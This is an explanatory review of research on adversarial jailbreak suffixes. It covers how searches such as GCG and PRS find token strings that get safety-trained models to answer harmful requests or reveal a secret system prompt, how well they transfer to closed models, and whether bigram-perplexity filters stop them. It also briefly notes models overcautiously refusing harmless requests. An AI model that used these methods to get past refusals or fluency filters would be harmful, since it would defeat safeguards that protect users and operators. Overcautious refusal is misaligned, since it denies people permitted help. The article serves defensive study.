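# Rare token sequences in jailbreaks, and whether fluency filters can stop them

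## What is an adversarial suffix, and what makes a token sequence rare?

An adversarial suffix is a string of text that an attacker appends to a harmful request to make a language model answer it instead of refusing. A person can write one by hand, but the suffixes discussed here come from automated search, in which a program tries many strings and keeps whichever makes a harmful answer most likely. The results often run together parts of words, stray punctuation, scraps of program code and unrelated nouns. People rarely write like that, so a simple defence would be to reject any input that does not look like natural text. Whether this defence can work depends on why the strings succeed and on what "rare" means, since the term is used for several different properties.

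### Tokens and training

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far. A token may be a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Words and Tokens*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2025), gives two reasons for not using whole words. Chinese, Japanese and Thai put no spaces between words, so it is often unclear where one ends. The number of distinct words also keeps growing as one collects more text, so no word list is complete. With fragments, a model can build any new word from tokens it already has.

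A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from very small units and repeatedly merges neighbouring ones, following rules learned from a sample of text. The vocabulary is fixed once these rules are learned. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) lists open models with vocabularies from 32,000 tokens (Meta's Llama 2) to 256,000 (Google's Gemma).

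In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. That text includes plenty of objectionable material, and a model fresh from pretraining has no particular tendency to refuse anything. Developers therefore add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. This is one kind of post-training, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) term for techniques applied after a model's initial training. Safety training can also make models refuse harmless requests. In *Against The Achilles' Heel*, a survey of attacks and defences, Lin, Mu and colleagues (2024) mention models that refuse to explain how to "kill" a Python process.

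### Jailbreaks, and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it should refuse. Adding an adversarial suffix is one way to build such an input, and others include role play, ciphers and persuasion.

Deciding whether a jailbreak has worked is harder than it sounds. A model may decline in polite words, agree and then write something useless, or give half an answer. Researchers hand the decision to a judge, a rule that takes the request and the model's answer and returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The attack success rate is the average of those verdicts over a set of test requests:

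attack success rate = (number of requests with verdict 1) / (number of requests tested)

Some judges count an attack as successful if the answer contains no stock phrases of apology, while others use a second language model to evaluate the answer. Lin and colleagues point out that published definitions of the success rate differ mainly in the choice of judge, so percentages from two papers may not measure the same thing. No perfect judge exists. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) observe in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* that anyone with a perfect judge would already have solved the jailbreak problem, presumably because the judge could screen every answer before a user saw it.

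Attacks also differ in the access they need. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which estimate how a small change to the input would change the output. Anyone who downloads an open model has this access. With black-box access, the attacker can only send text to the model and read its replies, like an ordinary customer of a commercial chatbot. An attacker can combine the two by developing a suffix with white-box access to an open model and then trying it on a closed one. Researchers call this transfer.

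### Bigrams and perplexity

To call a string unusual one needs a way of scoring it. The simplest uses bigrams, which are pairs of consecutive tokens (an n-gram is a run of n of them). A bigram model estimates the probability of a token from the one token before it, by counting:

P(b | a) = (times that b follows a) / (times that a occurs)

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, use counts from 9,332 queries about restaurants in Berkeley. The word "i" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so the estimated probability of "want" after "i" is 827/2,533, or about 0.33. They chose eight words that go well together, but half of the 64 possible pairs of these words never occurred in the data.

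A pair that happens to be missing from the counts gets probability zero, and a single zero makes the probability of the whole text zero. The usual fix is smoothing, which moves a little probability from the pairs that occurred to the pairs that did not. The crudest form adds 1 to every count, which gives "want want" a small but usable probability of about 0.0004 in the restaurant data.

Perplexity turns such probabilities into one number for a stretch of text. For tokens w₁ to wₙ it is

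perplexity = (1 / P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ))^(1/n)

where the probability of the whole stretch is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The exponent 1/n removes the effect of length. Without it every long text would look improbable, since each further token multiplies in another number below one.

If each word in "the cat sat down" is one token, a model might assign these (invented) probabilities: 0.1 to "the", 0.02 to "cat" after "the", 0.25 to "sat" after "the cat", and 0.2 to "down" after "the cat sat". The product is 0.0001. Its inverse is 10,000, and the fourth root of 10,000 is 10. The phrase therefore has a perplexity of 10, equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely tokens at each step. If "cathedral" replaces "down" and has a probability of 0.00002, the product falls to 0.00000001 and the perplexity rises to 100, even though the other three tokens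 are unchanged.

A text's perplexity depends on the model that scores it, so a perplexity figure means little unless the model is known. Jurafsky and Martin scored the same 1.5 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* with three models. A model that used only single-word frequencies gave a perplexity of 962, a bigram model, which looks at the one preceding word, gave 170, and a model that looked at the two preceding words gave 109. Large neural language models can also score text, and they take into account far more of the preceding text than a bigram model does.

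### Three meanings of "rare"

A single token can be rare by itself because developers usually build the tokenizer on a different, smaller sample of text than the one they train the model on. A string that is common in the sample can get its own token but hardly appear in training, so the model learns almost nothing about it. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which set off strange outputs. Land and Bartolo looked for such under-trained tokens by inspecting the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. They then tested the most suspicious 2% with prompts that make a model repeat an ordinary token with high probability, and counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1%. Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of a model's vocabulary, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had 556.

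Whether a token is under-trained depends on how well the tokenizer matches the model's training text, and has little to do with the string itself. GPT-2 and GPT-J share a tokenizer, yet Land and Bartolo confirmed 67 under-trained tokens in the largest GPT-2 model they tested and 200 in GPT-J. They suspect that GPT-J's training text differed more from the text used to build the tokenizer. They also mention, citing other work, that such tokens could help an attacker get around a model's guardrails, but their own experiments test detection of the tokens, not jailbreaks.

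A sequence can also be rare because it combines common tokens in an uncommon way. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a body of text that contains "ruby" and "slippers" but happens never to contain "ruby slippers". The absence of a long sequence is weak evidence that it is odd, because most long sentences are new and even the entire web is too small to give good counts for complete sentences. The absence of a pair from a very large collection is a stronger sign, though as "ruby slippers" shows, the pair need not be nonsense. Boreiko and colleagues measured the rarity of pairs of adjacent tokens, called bigrams, and found that effective attacks on open models of 1 to 13 billion parameters exploit infrequent ones.

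The third possibility is text that is common in pretraining but rare in safety training. Source code is the obvious candidate. A model may have seen enough code to continue it fluently, while nearly all the harmful requests in its safety training were plain questions in ordinary prose. The same could be true of text in a standard encoding, where a fixed rule replaces each letter with another symbol. Such input need not be hard for the model to predict, even though it differs from the examples that taught the model to refuse. The usual term for input unlike the training data, "out-of-distribution", is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies which training data is meant.

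Both the explanation for a suffix's success and the remedy depend on which kind of rarity is involved. If suffixes work because they contain under-trained tokens, a developer could strip those few hundred tokens from the input. If they work because they combine ordinary tokens in odd ways, perplexity is the natural measure to use, since it rises when a token is improbable given the tokens before it. If they work because safety training never covered that kind of text, perplexity may miss them, since well-formed code can score as ordinary under a model trained on code. A string can be rare in all three ways at once, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others, and high perplexity alone does not show why a suffix succeeded.

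### History: nonsense triggers from 2019 to 2023

Strings like these predate chatbots with safety training. Two papers set the pattern, but the models attacked in them are now several generations old, and the reported success rates do not apply to the systems of 2026.

In August 2019, Wallace, Feng and colleagues claimed in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* that one short sequence of tokens could push a model towards a chosen output whatever text it was attached to. They found these sequences using gradients, with white-box access to the model. Three unrelated words placed before film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, although they had excluded words that express sentiment from the search. They also attacked the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI. A six-token trigger made it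 produce racist text and also worked on a version three times the size. They called the GPT-2 triggers nonsensical.

Some of their triggers were ordinary words, though. Against models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, a single common negation word was enough, because that word was strongly associated with one answer in the training data. The method used whatever the model was sensitive to, so it did not need odd text to work.

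Wallace and colleagues ended by calling for grammatical triggers, which would be harder to notice. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reported triggers that fooled text classifiers and looked natural to human readers. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) still describes the earlier triggers as irregular strings that simple heuristics can easily detect, and gives this as the reason to search for more sensible ones.

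GPT-2 had no safety training. In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues attacked models trained to refuse harmful requests, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They claimed that automatic search could reliably break such models, contrary to other researchers' recent reports. They also claimed that a single suffix would work across many harmful requests, and that suffixes found on open models would transfer to commercial ones. Their search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), needs white-box access. They optimised one suffix on 25 harmful requests and tested it on 100 others. It succeeded on 98% of them with Vicuna, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, and on 84% with the Llama 2 chat model of the same size.

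The transfer results were more uneven, and they depend heavily on the counting rule. Without any attack, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of the test requests and GPT-4 with 8.0%. The better of two suffixes optimised on Vicuna raised both to about 34%. The headline figures, 86.6% for GPT-3.5 and 46.9% for GPT-4, come from trying several suffixes on each request and counting a success if any one of them worked. By that same generous rule Anthropic's Claude 2 complied with only 2.1%. (The paper gives slightly different numbers for the two GPT models in its text.)

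GCG searches for the suffix that makes the model most likely to begin its reply with an affirmative phrase that repeats the request, on the theory that a reply that begins this way will usually go on to comply. The search can place any token in the vocabulary next to any other, and its objective doesn't favor combinations that a person might have written.

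## Which sequences do successful suffixes use?

A search that can put any token next to any other will probably produce some unusual pairs. *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) compared the pairs of tokens in successful jailbreaks with the pairs in a very large body of text, and it is still the main evidence on what these jailbreak strings consist of. The team presented a revised version at ICML, a machine learning conference, in July 2025. The method stayed the same, but many of the numbers and one of the main conclusions changed.

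### Counting pairs in a trillion tokens

The text came from Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens built for pretraining research. Boreiko and colleagues took about a trillion tokens from seven of its sources: Wikipedia-related text (MegaWika), books from Project Gutenberg, questions and answers from Stack Exchange, scientific papers from arXiv, Reddit posts, source code and general web pages. They tokenized the text with the Llama 2 tokenizer and counted how often each two-token sequence appeared.

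To handle pairs that never occur, they used the add-one smoothing described earlier. In its standard form, with C for a count in the corpus, the probability of token b after token a is

P(b | a) = (C(a b) + 1) / (C(a) + 32,000)

The denominator grows by 32,000 because each of the 32,000 tokens in the Llama 2 vocabulary gets one extra count. Suppose token a occurs 10 million times. If b follows it 100,000 times, the probability is about 1 in 100. If b never follows it, the probability is about 1 in 10 million.

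The penalty for an absent pair therefore depends on how common the first token is. If the first token is very common, the pair had many chances to occur in the corpus, so the penalty is large. If the first token never occurs, every next token gets a probability of 1/32,000, the same as a uniform guess. The model thus penalizes odd combinations of common tokens much more than the under-trained tokens that Land and Bartolo looked for.

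The team scored text in windows of eight tokens. Each window contains seven pairs, so the perplexity formula takes a seventh root. With the invented numbers above, a window of seven ordinary pairs, each with a probability of 1 in 100, has a perplexity of 100. One absent pair raises this to only about 500, so a single typing error or unusual name doesn't make a window look extreme. Four absent pairs raise it to about 72,000, and seven raise it to 10 million.

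The team tested n-grams up to length six, using counts from a different corpus. Longer n-grams were worse at separating suffixes from natural text, even though pairs capture little grammar, because many harmless long sequences are also missing from the counts.

A large neural model would give a better estimate of how natural a text is, but its perplexity is hard to explain. A token may have a low probability, but one can't tell which documents, or which lack of documents, made it so. Each bigram has a count that anyone can look up and trace to its sources. The same bigram score also applies to attacks on different models. Boreiko and colleagues add that lookup takes little compute and that a simple table of counts should be harder to fool than a neural network.

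Bigram perplexity and Llama 2's own perplexity agree to some extent, with a correlation of 0.6 on windows from the cleaned version of Alpaca, a public set of instructions for language models. Dolma is a substitute for the Llama models' training data, so a pair missing from the Dolma counts may still have occurred in that data.

### Suffixes against Llama 2

The clearest result is for PRS, an attack by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion that combines a fixed prompt template with a suffix found by random search over tokens. Boreiko and colleagues ran it with 25-token suffixes on 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. They used a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, trained for the task, to judge whether each attack succeeded. Its verdicts matched those of human graders on 92% of 2,000 answers, so the jailbreaks counted as successful probably include a few failures.

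They ranked all bigrams in the corpus by frequency and plotted where the bigrams from successful jailbreaks fell. Bigrams from ordinary Alpaca prompts were mostly common. The PRS bigrams used against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model were much rarer, and the attack relied heavily on pairs that never occur in the corpus.

The team also ran PRS under a fluency constraint, which ruled out any string with a window above a fixed bigram perplexity. The 2025 version gives these medians for the attack on Llama 2:

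| Measured with | PRS without the constraint | PRS with the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma bigram model | 12,056,473 | 36,045 |
| Llama 2 itself (7 billion parameters) | 784,487 | 56,338 |

Treating every token in the vocabulary as equally likely gives a perplexity of 32,000, so 12 million is extremely high. In a trillion tokens, the average token occurs about 31 million times, but most occur less often because a few very common tokens raise the average. A median of 12 million is therefore roughly what one would expect if none of the seven pairs in a window had ever occurred. The 2024 version put the two bigram medians at about 32 million and 30,000. The exact values evidently depend on the details of the run, but the gap is very large in both versions.

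The constrained suffixes are more ordinary than the unconstrained ones, but still unusual compared with natural text. Their median is just under the limit of 38,276, which the team chose so that 99.9% of windows from natural text would fall below it. The search seems to have produced suffixes nearly as unusual as the limit allowed.

The improvement was also much smaller when measured with Llama 2. Bigram perplexity fell by a factor of more than 300, but Llama 2's perplexity fell by a factor of 14 and stayed above the value for a blind guess. The 2024 version describes bigram perplexity as an upper bound on Llama 2's, yet in the later medians for constrained suffixes, Llama 2's perplexity is the higher of the two. Presumably the constraint made the pairs of adjacent tokens more plausible but left the sentences as senseless as before. This fits the team's printed examples, in which the unconstrained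 suffix mixes word fragments from several languages and scripts with brackets and bits of markup, while the constrained one consists mostly of everyday English words in an order that nobody would write.

In the rank plots, too, the constrained suffixes move towards common bigrams and rarely use absent ones, which Boreiko and colleagues describe as closer alignment with natural text. This shift is little evidence of what Llama 2 responds to, because the search constraints largely forced it. According to the 2025 version, constrained PRS drew its replacement tokens from the 100,000 most likely bigrams and discarded any string over the limit. Some of these suffixes still worked, so a jailbreak doesn't need absent pairs, even though they are common in the suffixes that an unrestricted search finds.

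### Llama 3.1 and Vicuna

Against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, unconstrained PRS suffixes are already closer to ordinary text, and the constraint shifts them less. The filter still rejected every successful unconstrained suffix.

The suffixes that succeed against Llama 3.1 look more natural than those that succeed against Llama 2, but some of the difference may come from the measurement. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, four times the size of Llama 2's, but the team counted all bigrams with the Llama 2 tokenizer. A long word that is one token for Llama 3.1 may be three tokens for Llama 2. The two bigrams inside that word then look common, because they occur wherever the word does. A random string of Llama 3.1 tokens would therefore probably score as more natural than an equally random string of Llama 2 tokens. Repeating the counts with Llama 3.1's own tokenizer would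 show how much of the difference remains.

In the 2024 version, PRS succeeded more often against Llama 3.1 with the constraint (28%) than without it (16%). Boreiko and colleagues speculated that Meta had included adversarial inputs in the safety training of the Llama 3 models, and that the models had learned to treat infrequent tokens as a sign of an unsafe request. If so, an attacker would do better with common tokens. But in the 2025 version, unconstrained PRS succeeded on 97% of requests to the same model, which leaves almost no room for the constraint to help. The explanation may still be right, but the difference it was meant to explain no longer appears.

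On the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, PRS showed a third pattern, using the same small set of bigrams for nearly all requests. The team attributes this to Vicuna's defences being so weak that the attack succeeds without exploring much. PRS starts from a template and a suffix prepared in advance, so when it succeeds almost at once, the final suffix is largely unchanged. Its bigrams then reflect an earlier search, perhaps on another model, and provide very little information about Vicuna. The same could be true of Llama 2, but to a lesser degree, because a harder target forces the search to replace more of the starting suffix. Vicuna and Llama 2 share a tokenizer, so the vocabulary can't explain the difference between them.

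### Code and Reddit

A bigram that occurs in the corpus can be typical of one kind of text. For example, a closing bracket followed by a backslash is unusual in a novel but normal in a program. Boreiko and colleagues therefore looked up how often each bigram in the jailbreaks occurred in each of the seven sources. If a bigram occurs 900 times in code and 100 times on Reddit (invented numbers), 90% of its occurrences are in code. The researchers then compared the resulting mix with each source's share of the whole corpus, since a large source will contribute many bigrams to any text.

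Boreiko and colleagues assigned pairs to sources only for constrained attacks, which makes practical sense because a pair that occurs in no source cannot be assigned to one. As a result, the study's two best-known findings come from different sets of strings. They found the heavy use of absent pairs in unconstrained PRS suffixes, and the link to particular kinds of text in suffixes from which the filter had already removed most of the extreme pairs. In their abstract, they combine both findings in one sentence, where they write that effective attacks select bigrams that are either absent from real text or rare and specific to certain datasets.

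Code contributed strongly for most of the six models, with both PRS and GCG. There are several exceptions:

- Against Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), GCG suffixes drew more on Reddit and less on code than the corpus as a whole does, although two figure captions in the 2025 version disagree about this case.
- Against the same Llama 2 model, Gemma (7 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), PRS suffixes had about the same mix of sources as the corpus.
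- Against Llama 3 (8 billion), the 2024 version contradicts itself. Its introduction and a figure caption link GCG to code and PRS to more natural text such as Reddit and books, while the analysis section has it the other way round.

The abstract's example of a source for rare n-grams changed accordingly, from code in 2024 to "Reddit or code" in 2025. Reddit is informal prose, which is very different from code. If both can supply the n-grams, it is hard to argue that suffixes work because they look like programs.

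The team suggests that PRS matches the corpus on Llama 2, Gemma and Llama 3.1 because these models are more robust, so the attack has to explore every type of text. A simpler explanation is that an attack that draws its candidates from the most likely bigrams in a corpus will tend to reproduce that corpus's mix of sources, unless the target model steers the search toward other sources. GCG is more informative because it used the model's gradients to choose among all the tokens that passed the filter, but it succeeded much less often. In the 2024 version, its success rate against Llama 3 under the constraint was 8% of 300 requests, so the breakdown for that model is based on about two dozen suffixes of 20 tokens each.

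The tokenizer also matters here, because the pairs in suffixes against Gemma and the Llama 3 models are pairs of Llama 2 tokens, which those models never processed in that form.

Even a firm link between successful suffixes and code wouldn't show why those suffixes work. Code-like suffixes might work because safety training covered little code, but this study has no bigram counts from safety training data, so the finding doesn't test that explanation.

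### No failed suffixes to compare with

All these comparisons measure successful jailbreaks against Dolma and Alpaca. The team didn't report the same rank plots for failed suffixes or random token strings, so readers can't tell whether rare bigrams helped.

Boreiko and colleagues write that effective attacks "exploit and abuse infrequent bigrams", but they measured only that effective attacks contain such bigrams. The published data don't show whether suffixes that failed against Llama 2 contain fewer absent pairs than those that succeeded. If they contain just as many, rarity would be a by-product of searching without regard to fluency, and a developer who taught the model to cope with rare pairs might gain nothing. If they contain clearly fewer, rarity would at least be associated with success, and it would be worth asking why.

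Their summary for lay readers goes further and refers to infrequent words, which is misleading because the words themselves can be quite common. In *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*, Wang and Qi (2025) examined 100 suffixes per model on three open models and found that the most frequent word was "Sure" in GCG suffixes and "Step" in suffixes from their own attack.

### Rare n-grams in attacks on text classifiers

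An earlier study of a different kind of attack did include a control. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, studied attacks that make a classifier give the wrong label by replacing words in a text with words of similar meaning. They ran six such attacks on 1,000 film reviews and news items, against three types of classifier. For each text they took the average count of its n-grams in the classifier's training data:

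Φₙ(x) = (sum of the training-set counts of all n-grams in x) / (number of n-grams in x)

They then checked whether the attack lowered this average, a change they call "n-gram frequency descend". In one of their examples, an attack replaces "impressed" with "stunning". Counting single words would miss the fall, because "stunning" is more common in the training data (22 occurrences instead of 6). But the two pairs it forms with its neighbours never occur there, while the original pairs occurred once and four times.

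These are the results across all attacks, models and datasets:

| Length of n-gram | Average count fell | Stayed the same | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.3% | 0.8% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 93.5% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 87.3% | 10.6% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 72.6% | 26.2% | 1.2% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the tendency is strongest for bigrams, but this depends on how one treats ties. On average, 97% of ties are cases in which neither the old n-gram nor the new one occurs in the training data, so the count could not fall. Without ties, the share of falls is about 92% for single words, 96% for bigrams and 98% for the two longer lengths. Bigrams are the practical choice because they leave few ties, which is much the same reason the Dolma model stops at pairs.

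The control used film reviews with words replaced at random. Each review had one version with a lower average count and one with a higher count. The classifiers did worse on the lower-count versions and about as well as usual on the higher-count ones. Rarity alone was therefore enough to hurt these models, even with no attacker choosing the words.

They also trained classifiers on examples altered to contain rarer n-grams. On film reviews, using bigram counts to choose the changes raised average accuracy under attack from 10.7% to 69.3%. The usual method, which uses gradients to find the most damaging changes, reached 68.2%. On news items, accuracy was 59.1% with ordinary training, 85.5% with bigram counts and 86.1% with gradients. Bigram counts did about as well as gradients, which suggests that the gradient method was largely picking changes that made n-grams rarer.

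This makes it more plausible that rare pairs matter in jailbreaks too, but the two settings differ. The classifiers were trained on small collections of reviews and news that lack many ordinary phrases, while chat models are trained on a large part of the internet. Mislabeling a film review is also a different failure from giving a harmful answer. Finally, the attacks on classifiers started from human-written sentences, which tend to use the usual word in each place, so most replacements make them rarer. An adversarial suffix does not start from an existing sentence.

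No other group appears to have repeated the Dolma count on jailbreaks, and the newest models in that count date from 2024. The suffixes from *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) would allow a better test. The researchers used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, each for a single harmful request, and then tried them on other requests. A classifier graded each answer from 0 to 1. The suffixes varied widely in strength, and most worked on at least 2% of the requests tested. The researchers didn't measure how rare the bigrams were, but someone could do so to check whether the stronger suffixes contain rarer bigrams than the weaker ones.

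They did compare GCG suffixes with random ones in a single test, in which the attacker also supplies the first words of the model's answer. The GCG suffixes made this attack more effective than the random ones did. The random suffixes presumably contain many absent pairs too, so at least in that test, something besides rarity must have given the GCG suffixes their advantage.

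## Does rarity help the attack, or are most possible sequences simply rare?

Successful suffixes contain many rare pairs of tokens, but this could be true even if rare pairs did nothing for the attack. Almost every possible string of tokens is unnatural, so a program that searches without regard to naturalness will nearly always return something unnatural. If rarity is only a by-product of the search, an attacker who faces a filter can look for natural-looking suffixes and expect to find some that work. The causal explanation is that rare strings help the attack, either because they change the model's output more strongly than ordinary text can or because the model refuses them less strongly. In that case, the filter takes away something the attack needs.

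### What the search rewards

GCG and its relatives try to minimise a loss, a number that falls as the attack improves. Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-GCG*, write it as

loss = −log P(target | request, suffix)

The attack tries to make the model begin its reply with an affirmative opening, whose probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the opening has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the product is about 0.001 and the loss, which is the negative log of the product, is about 6.9. A suffix that raises each probability to 0.9 lowers the loss to about 1.1. In outline, the search starts with a suffix of filler text, swaps tokens in it, and keeps a swap if the loss falls.

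The formula treats the suffix as given and leaves out the suffix's own probability, so a fluent sentence and a jumble of fragments get the same score if they have the same effect on the reply. Wang and Qi give this as the reason that neither GCG nor their own attack produces meaningful suffixes. Their attack uses a different objective, which favours tokens related to formatting. Its suffixes are still nonsense, but they have lower perplexity than GCG's under Llama 2 and Vicuna (7 billion parameters each). How rare the suffixes are therefore depends partly on the objective, even when the objective doesn't include fluency.

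The loss also covers only the start of the reply. Boreiko and colleagues found that, under a safety-focused system prompt (standing instructions from the operator), the 7-billion-parameter Gemma often produced the target opening and then immediately refused.

### Counting the strings

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible suffixes of 20 tokens. If ordinary text offers about 20 plausible continuations after each token, then 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, of those suffixes are natural, which is about one in 10⁶⁴. The figure of 20 is a guess, but even with 1,000 plausible continuations per token, only about one in 10³⁰ would be natural.

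Boreiko and colleagues ran GCG for up to 500 steps with 512 candidates at each step, or up to 256,000 strings. If GCG drew these strings at random, the chance that even one was natural would be effectively zero.

A real search favours strings that lower the loss, so it also matters how often natural and unnatural strings work. If one string in a billion works, whether natural or not, there are about 10⁸¹ unnatural suffixes that work and 10¹⁷ natural ones. If natural strings are instead a million times more likely to work than unnatural ones, the number of natural suffixes that work rises to 10²³, but the unnatural ones still outnumber them by a factor of 10⁵⁸. We would therefore expect rare pairs in successful suffixes whether rarity helps the attack, makes no difference or even hinders it, so we can't tell from the Dolma counts which is true.

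The counting argument does not show which unnatural strings succeed, and most fail. Random strings of tokens are just as rare, but *Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) reports that chat models typically reply that the question makes no sense. Rarity alone is not enough, though it could still help a string that has other useful properties.

### What each explanation predicts

Restricting the search to common bigrams would help distinguish the two explanations. If suffixes are rare only because most possible sequences are, the attack may take longer, since fewer swaps are allowed, but it should eventually succeed about as often as before because plenty of working strings remain. If rarity helps the attack, the success rate should fall further as the constraint tightens and stay low however long the search runs. In that case, suffixes with rarer bigrams should also work better than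 others of the same length.

The two versions of the causal explanation imply different results on harmless tasks. If rare strings work because they make the model less likely to refuse, they should have no advantage on tasks it has no reason to refuse, whereas if they have a stronger effect on the model's output in general, they should have an advantage on all tasks.

### The same search with harmless targets

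Cherepanova and Zou used GCG to find 20-token prompts that would make a chat model reproduce a given sentence exactly. They took 200 sentences each from Wikipedia, news headlines, corporate emails and a collection of toxic text, and attacked the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The prompts were nonsense, even though three of the four sources were harmless. Their average perplexity under Llama 2 was about 124,000, compared with 105,000 for random tokens and 60 for natural prompts (converted from the paper's logarithms). The search evidently produces rare strings even when it has no refusal to overcome, as expected if rarity is a by-product.

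The optimised prompts were slightly more ordered than random strings. Cherepanova and Zou measured how uncertain each token is given the one before it, and the optimised prompts scored about a fifth of the way from random strings to natural prompts.

They also compared the nonsense prompts with a plain request to repeat the sentence. These are the typical (geometric mean) probabilities that the 7-billion-parameter models gave to each token of the target:

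| Model and target | Plain request | Successful nonsense prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Wikipedia sentences | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Llama 2, toxic sentences | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Vicuna, Wikipedia sentences | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna, toxic sentences | 0.78 | 0.84 |

Llama 2 responded more strongly to nonsense than to a plain request, even for harmless sentences. This is only weak evidence that odd strings affect a model more strongly, because each nonsense prompt came from 1,000 search steps, while the researchers did not optimise the plain request. Even so, the plain request did better on Vicuna for Wikipedia sentences.

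The difference between toxic and harmless sentences is more informative. With a plain request, both models gave toxic sentences a lower probability than Wikipedia sentences, as expected of models trained to refuse. Nonsense prompts reversed this order, and the same happened with the two 13-billion-parameter models. Cherepanova and Zou conclude that safety training may not cover such unfamiliar prompts, which is the weaker-refusal version of the causal explanation. But unlike a suffix attack, which leaves the harmful request in plain language, their nonsense prompts contained no readable request, so there may have been nothing harmful for the model to detect.

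Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, searched for inputs of about ten tokens that would strongly activate a chosen feature inside Gemma 2, an open model with 2 billion parameters. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activations that responds to some pattern, such as text about magnets. This task doesn't involve a reply, but GCG still usually produced gibberish, which they put down to the lack of any constraint on the sequence.

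They also ran BEAST, which builds up text from tokens the model considers likely. Across 486 features, GCG found the stronger input in 56% of cases and BEAST in 44%, so unnatural text had only a small advantage. The gap is wider in jailbreaks, where Boreiko and colleagues report success rates of 32% for GCG and 10% for BEAST on the chat version of the same model. This is only weak evidence that unnatural text has a particular advantage against refusal, because the features respond mostly to patterns in ordinary text, which favours BEAST. The two methods also differ in more than fluency, since BEAST can't go back and replace a token.

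### Restricting the search

The most direct test is to constrain a jailbreak search and measure how often it still succeeds. Boreiko and colleagues did this on ten open models, using the bigram filter that passes 99.9% of natural text. Average success fell from 89% to 82% for PRS and from 28% to 24% for GCG. With a stricter filter that passes 95% of natural text, PRS had difficulty exceeding 25% success on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

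The small drop under the mild filter gives little support to the by-product explanation, because that filter allows a lot of odd text. Its perplexity limit of 38,276 is higher than the perplexity of a blind guess among 32,000 tokens. With the invented numbers used earlier (1 in 100 for an ordinary pair, 1 in 10 million for an absent one), a window could pass with three of its seven pairs absent. The result shows that attacks can do without the most extreme strings, but they may still need rare pairs.

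The larger drop under the strict filter fits the causal explanation, but it could also occur if rarity is only a by-product, because the filter makes the search harder. Suppose again that each token has 20 plausible continuations. A randomly chosen replacement then has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of fitting the token before it, and a similar chance of fitting the token after it. If these chances were independent, only about one token in 2.6 million would fit both, and the vocabulary has just 32,000 tokens. In real language more replacements fit, since one noun can often replace another. Even so, a search that changes one or two tokens at a time will often reach natural text that no allowed swap can improve for the attack. There may therefore be natural, effective suffixes that the search never finds.

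*ADAPT* shows this difficulty on a harmless task. When Cardoso and colleagues added a penalty for improbable text to GCG's objective, the search found weaker inputs, and heavier penalties made the inputs weaker still. The task involved no refusal, so a drop in success under a fluency constraint isn't evidence that rare text weakens refusal.

The constrained and unconstrained jailbreak searches also differed in other ways. Under the filter, the program first had to alter any parts of PRS's prepared template and suffix that didn't pass, which probably reduced the advantage of starting from them. In a test with 50 requests on Llama 2, the median constrained attack used about 50% more compute than the unconstrained one. PRS stops early once the target word is almost certain, so the number of candidates tried varied between requests.

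One can also restrict the vocabulary instead of the sequence. Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, used GCG to make the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 reveal its system prompt, which it had instructions to keep secret. They repeated the search with different sets of allowed tokens:

| Allowed tokens | Size of the set | Success compared with the standard set |
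|---|---|---|
| Ordinary keyboard characters (the standard set) | 25,420 | – |
| The same without code tokens | 24,021 | Lower |
| English words only | Not given | Lower |
| Non-Latin characters | 6,090 | Slightly higher |
| Symbols without letters | 1,582 | Slightly higher |

The number of possible strings can't explain this pattern. For a 20-token suffix, the symbol set allows about 10²⁴ times fewer strings than the standard set, yet it did slightly better. Removing the code tokens reduced success, even though it shrinks the vocabulary by only 5.5%. Something about symbols and code evidently helps with this task, but it need not be rarity, because runs of brackets are common in source code, and English words in a senseless order are still unnatural.

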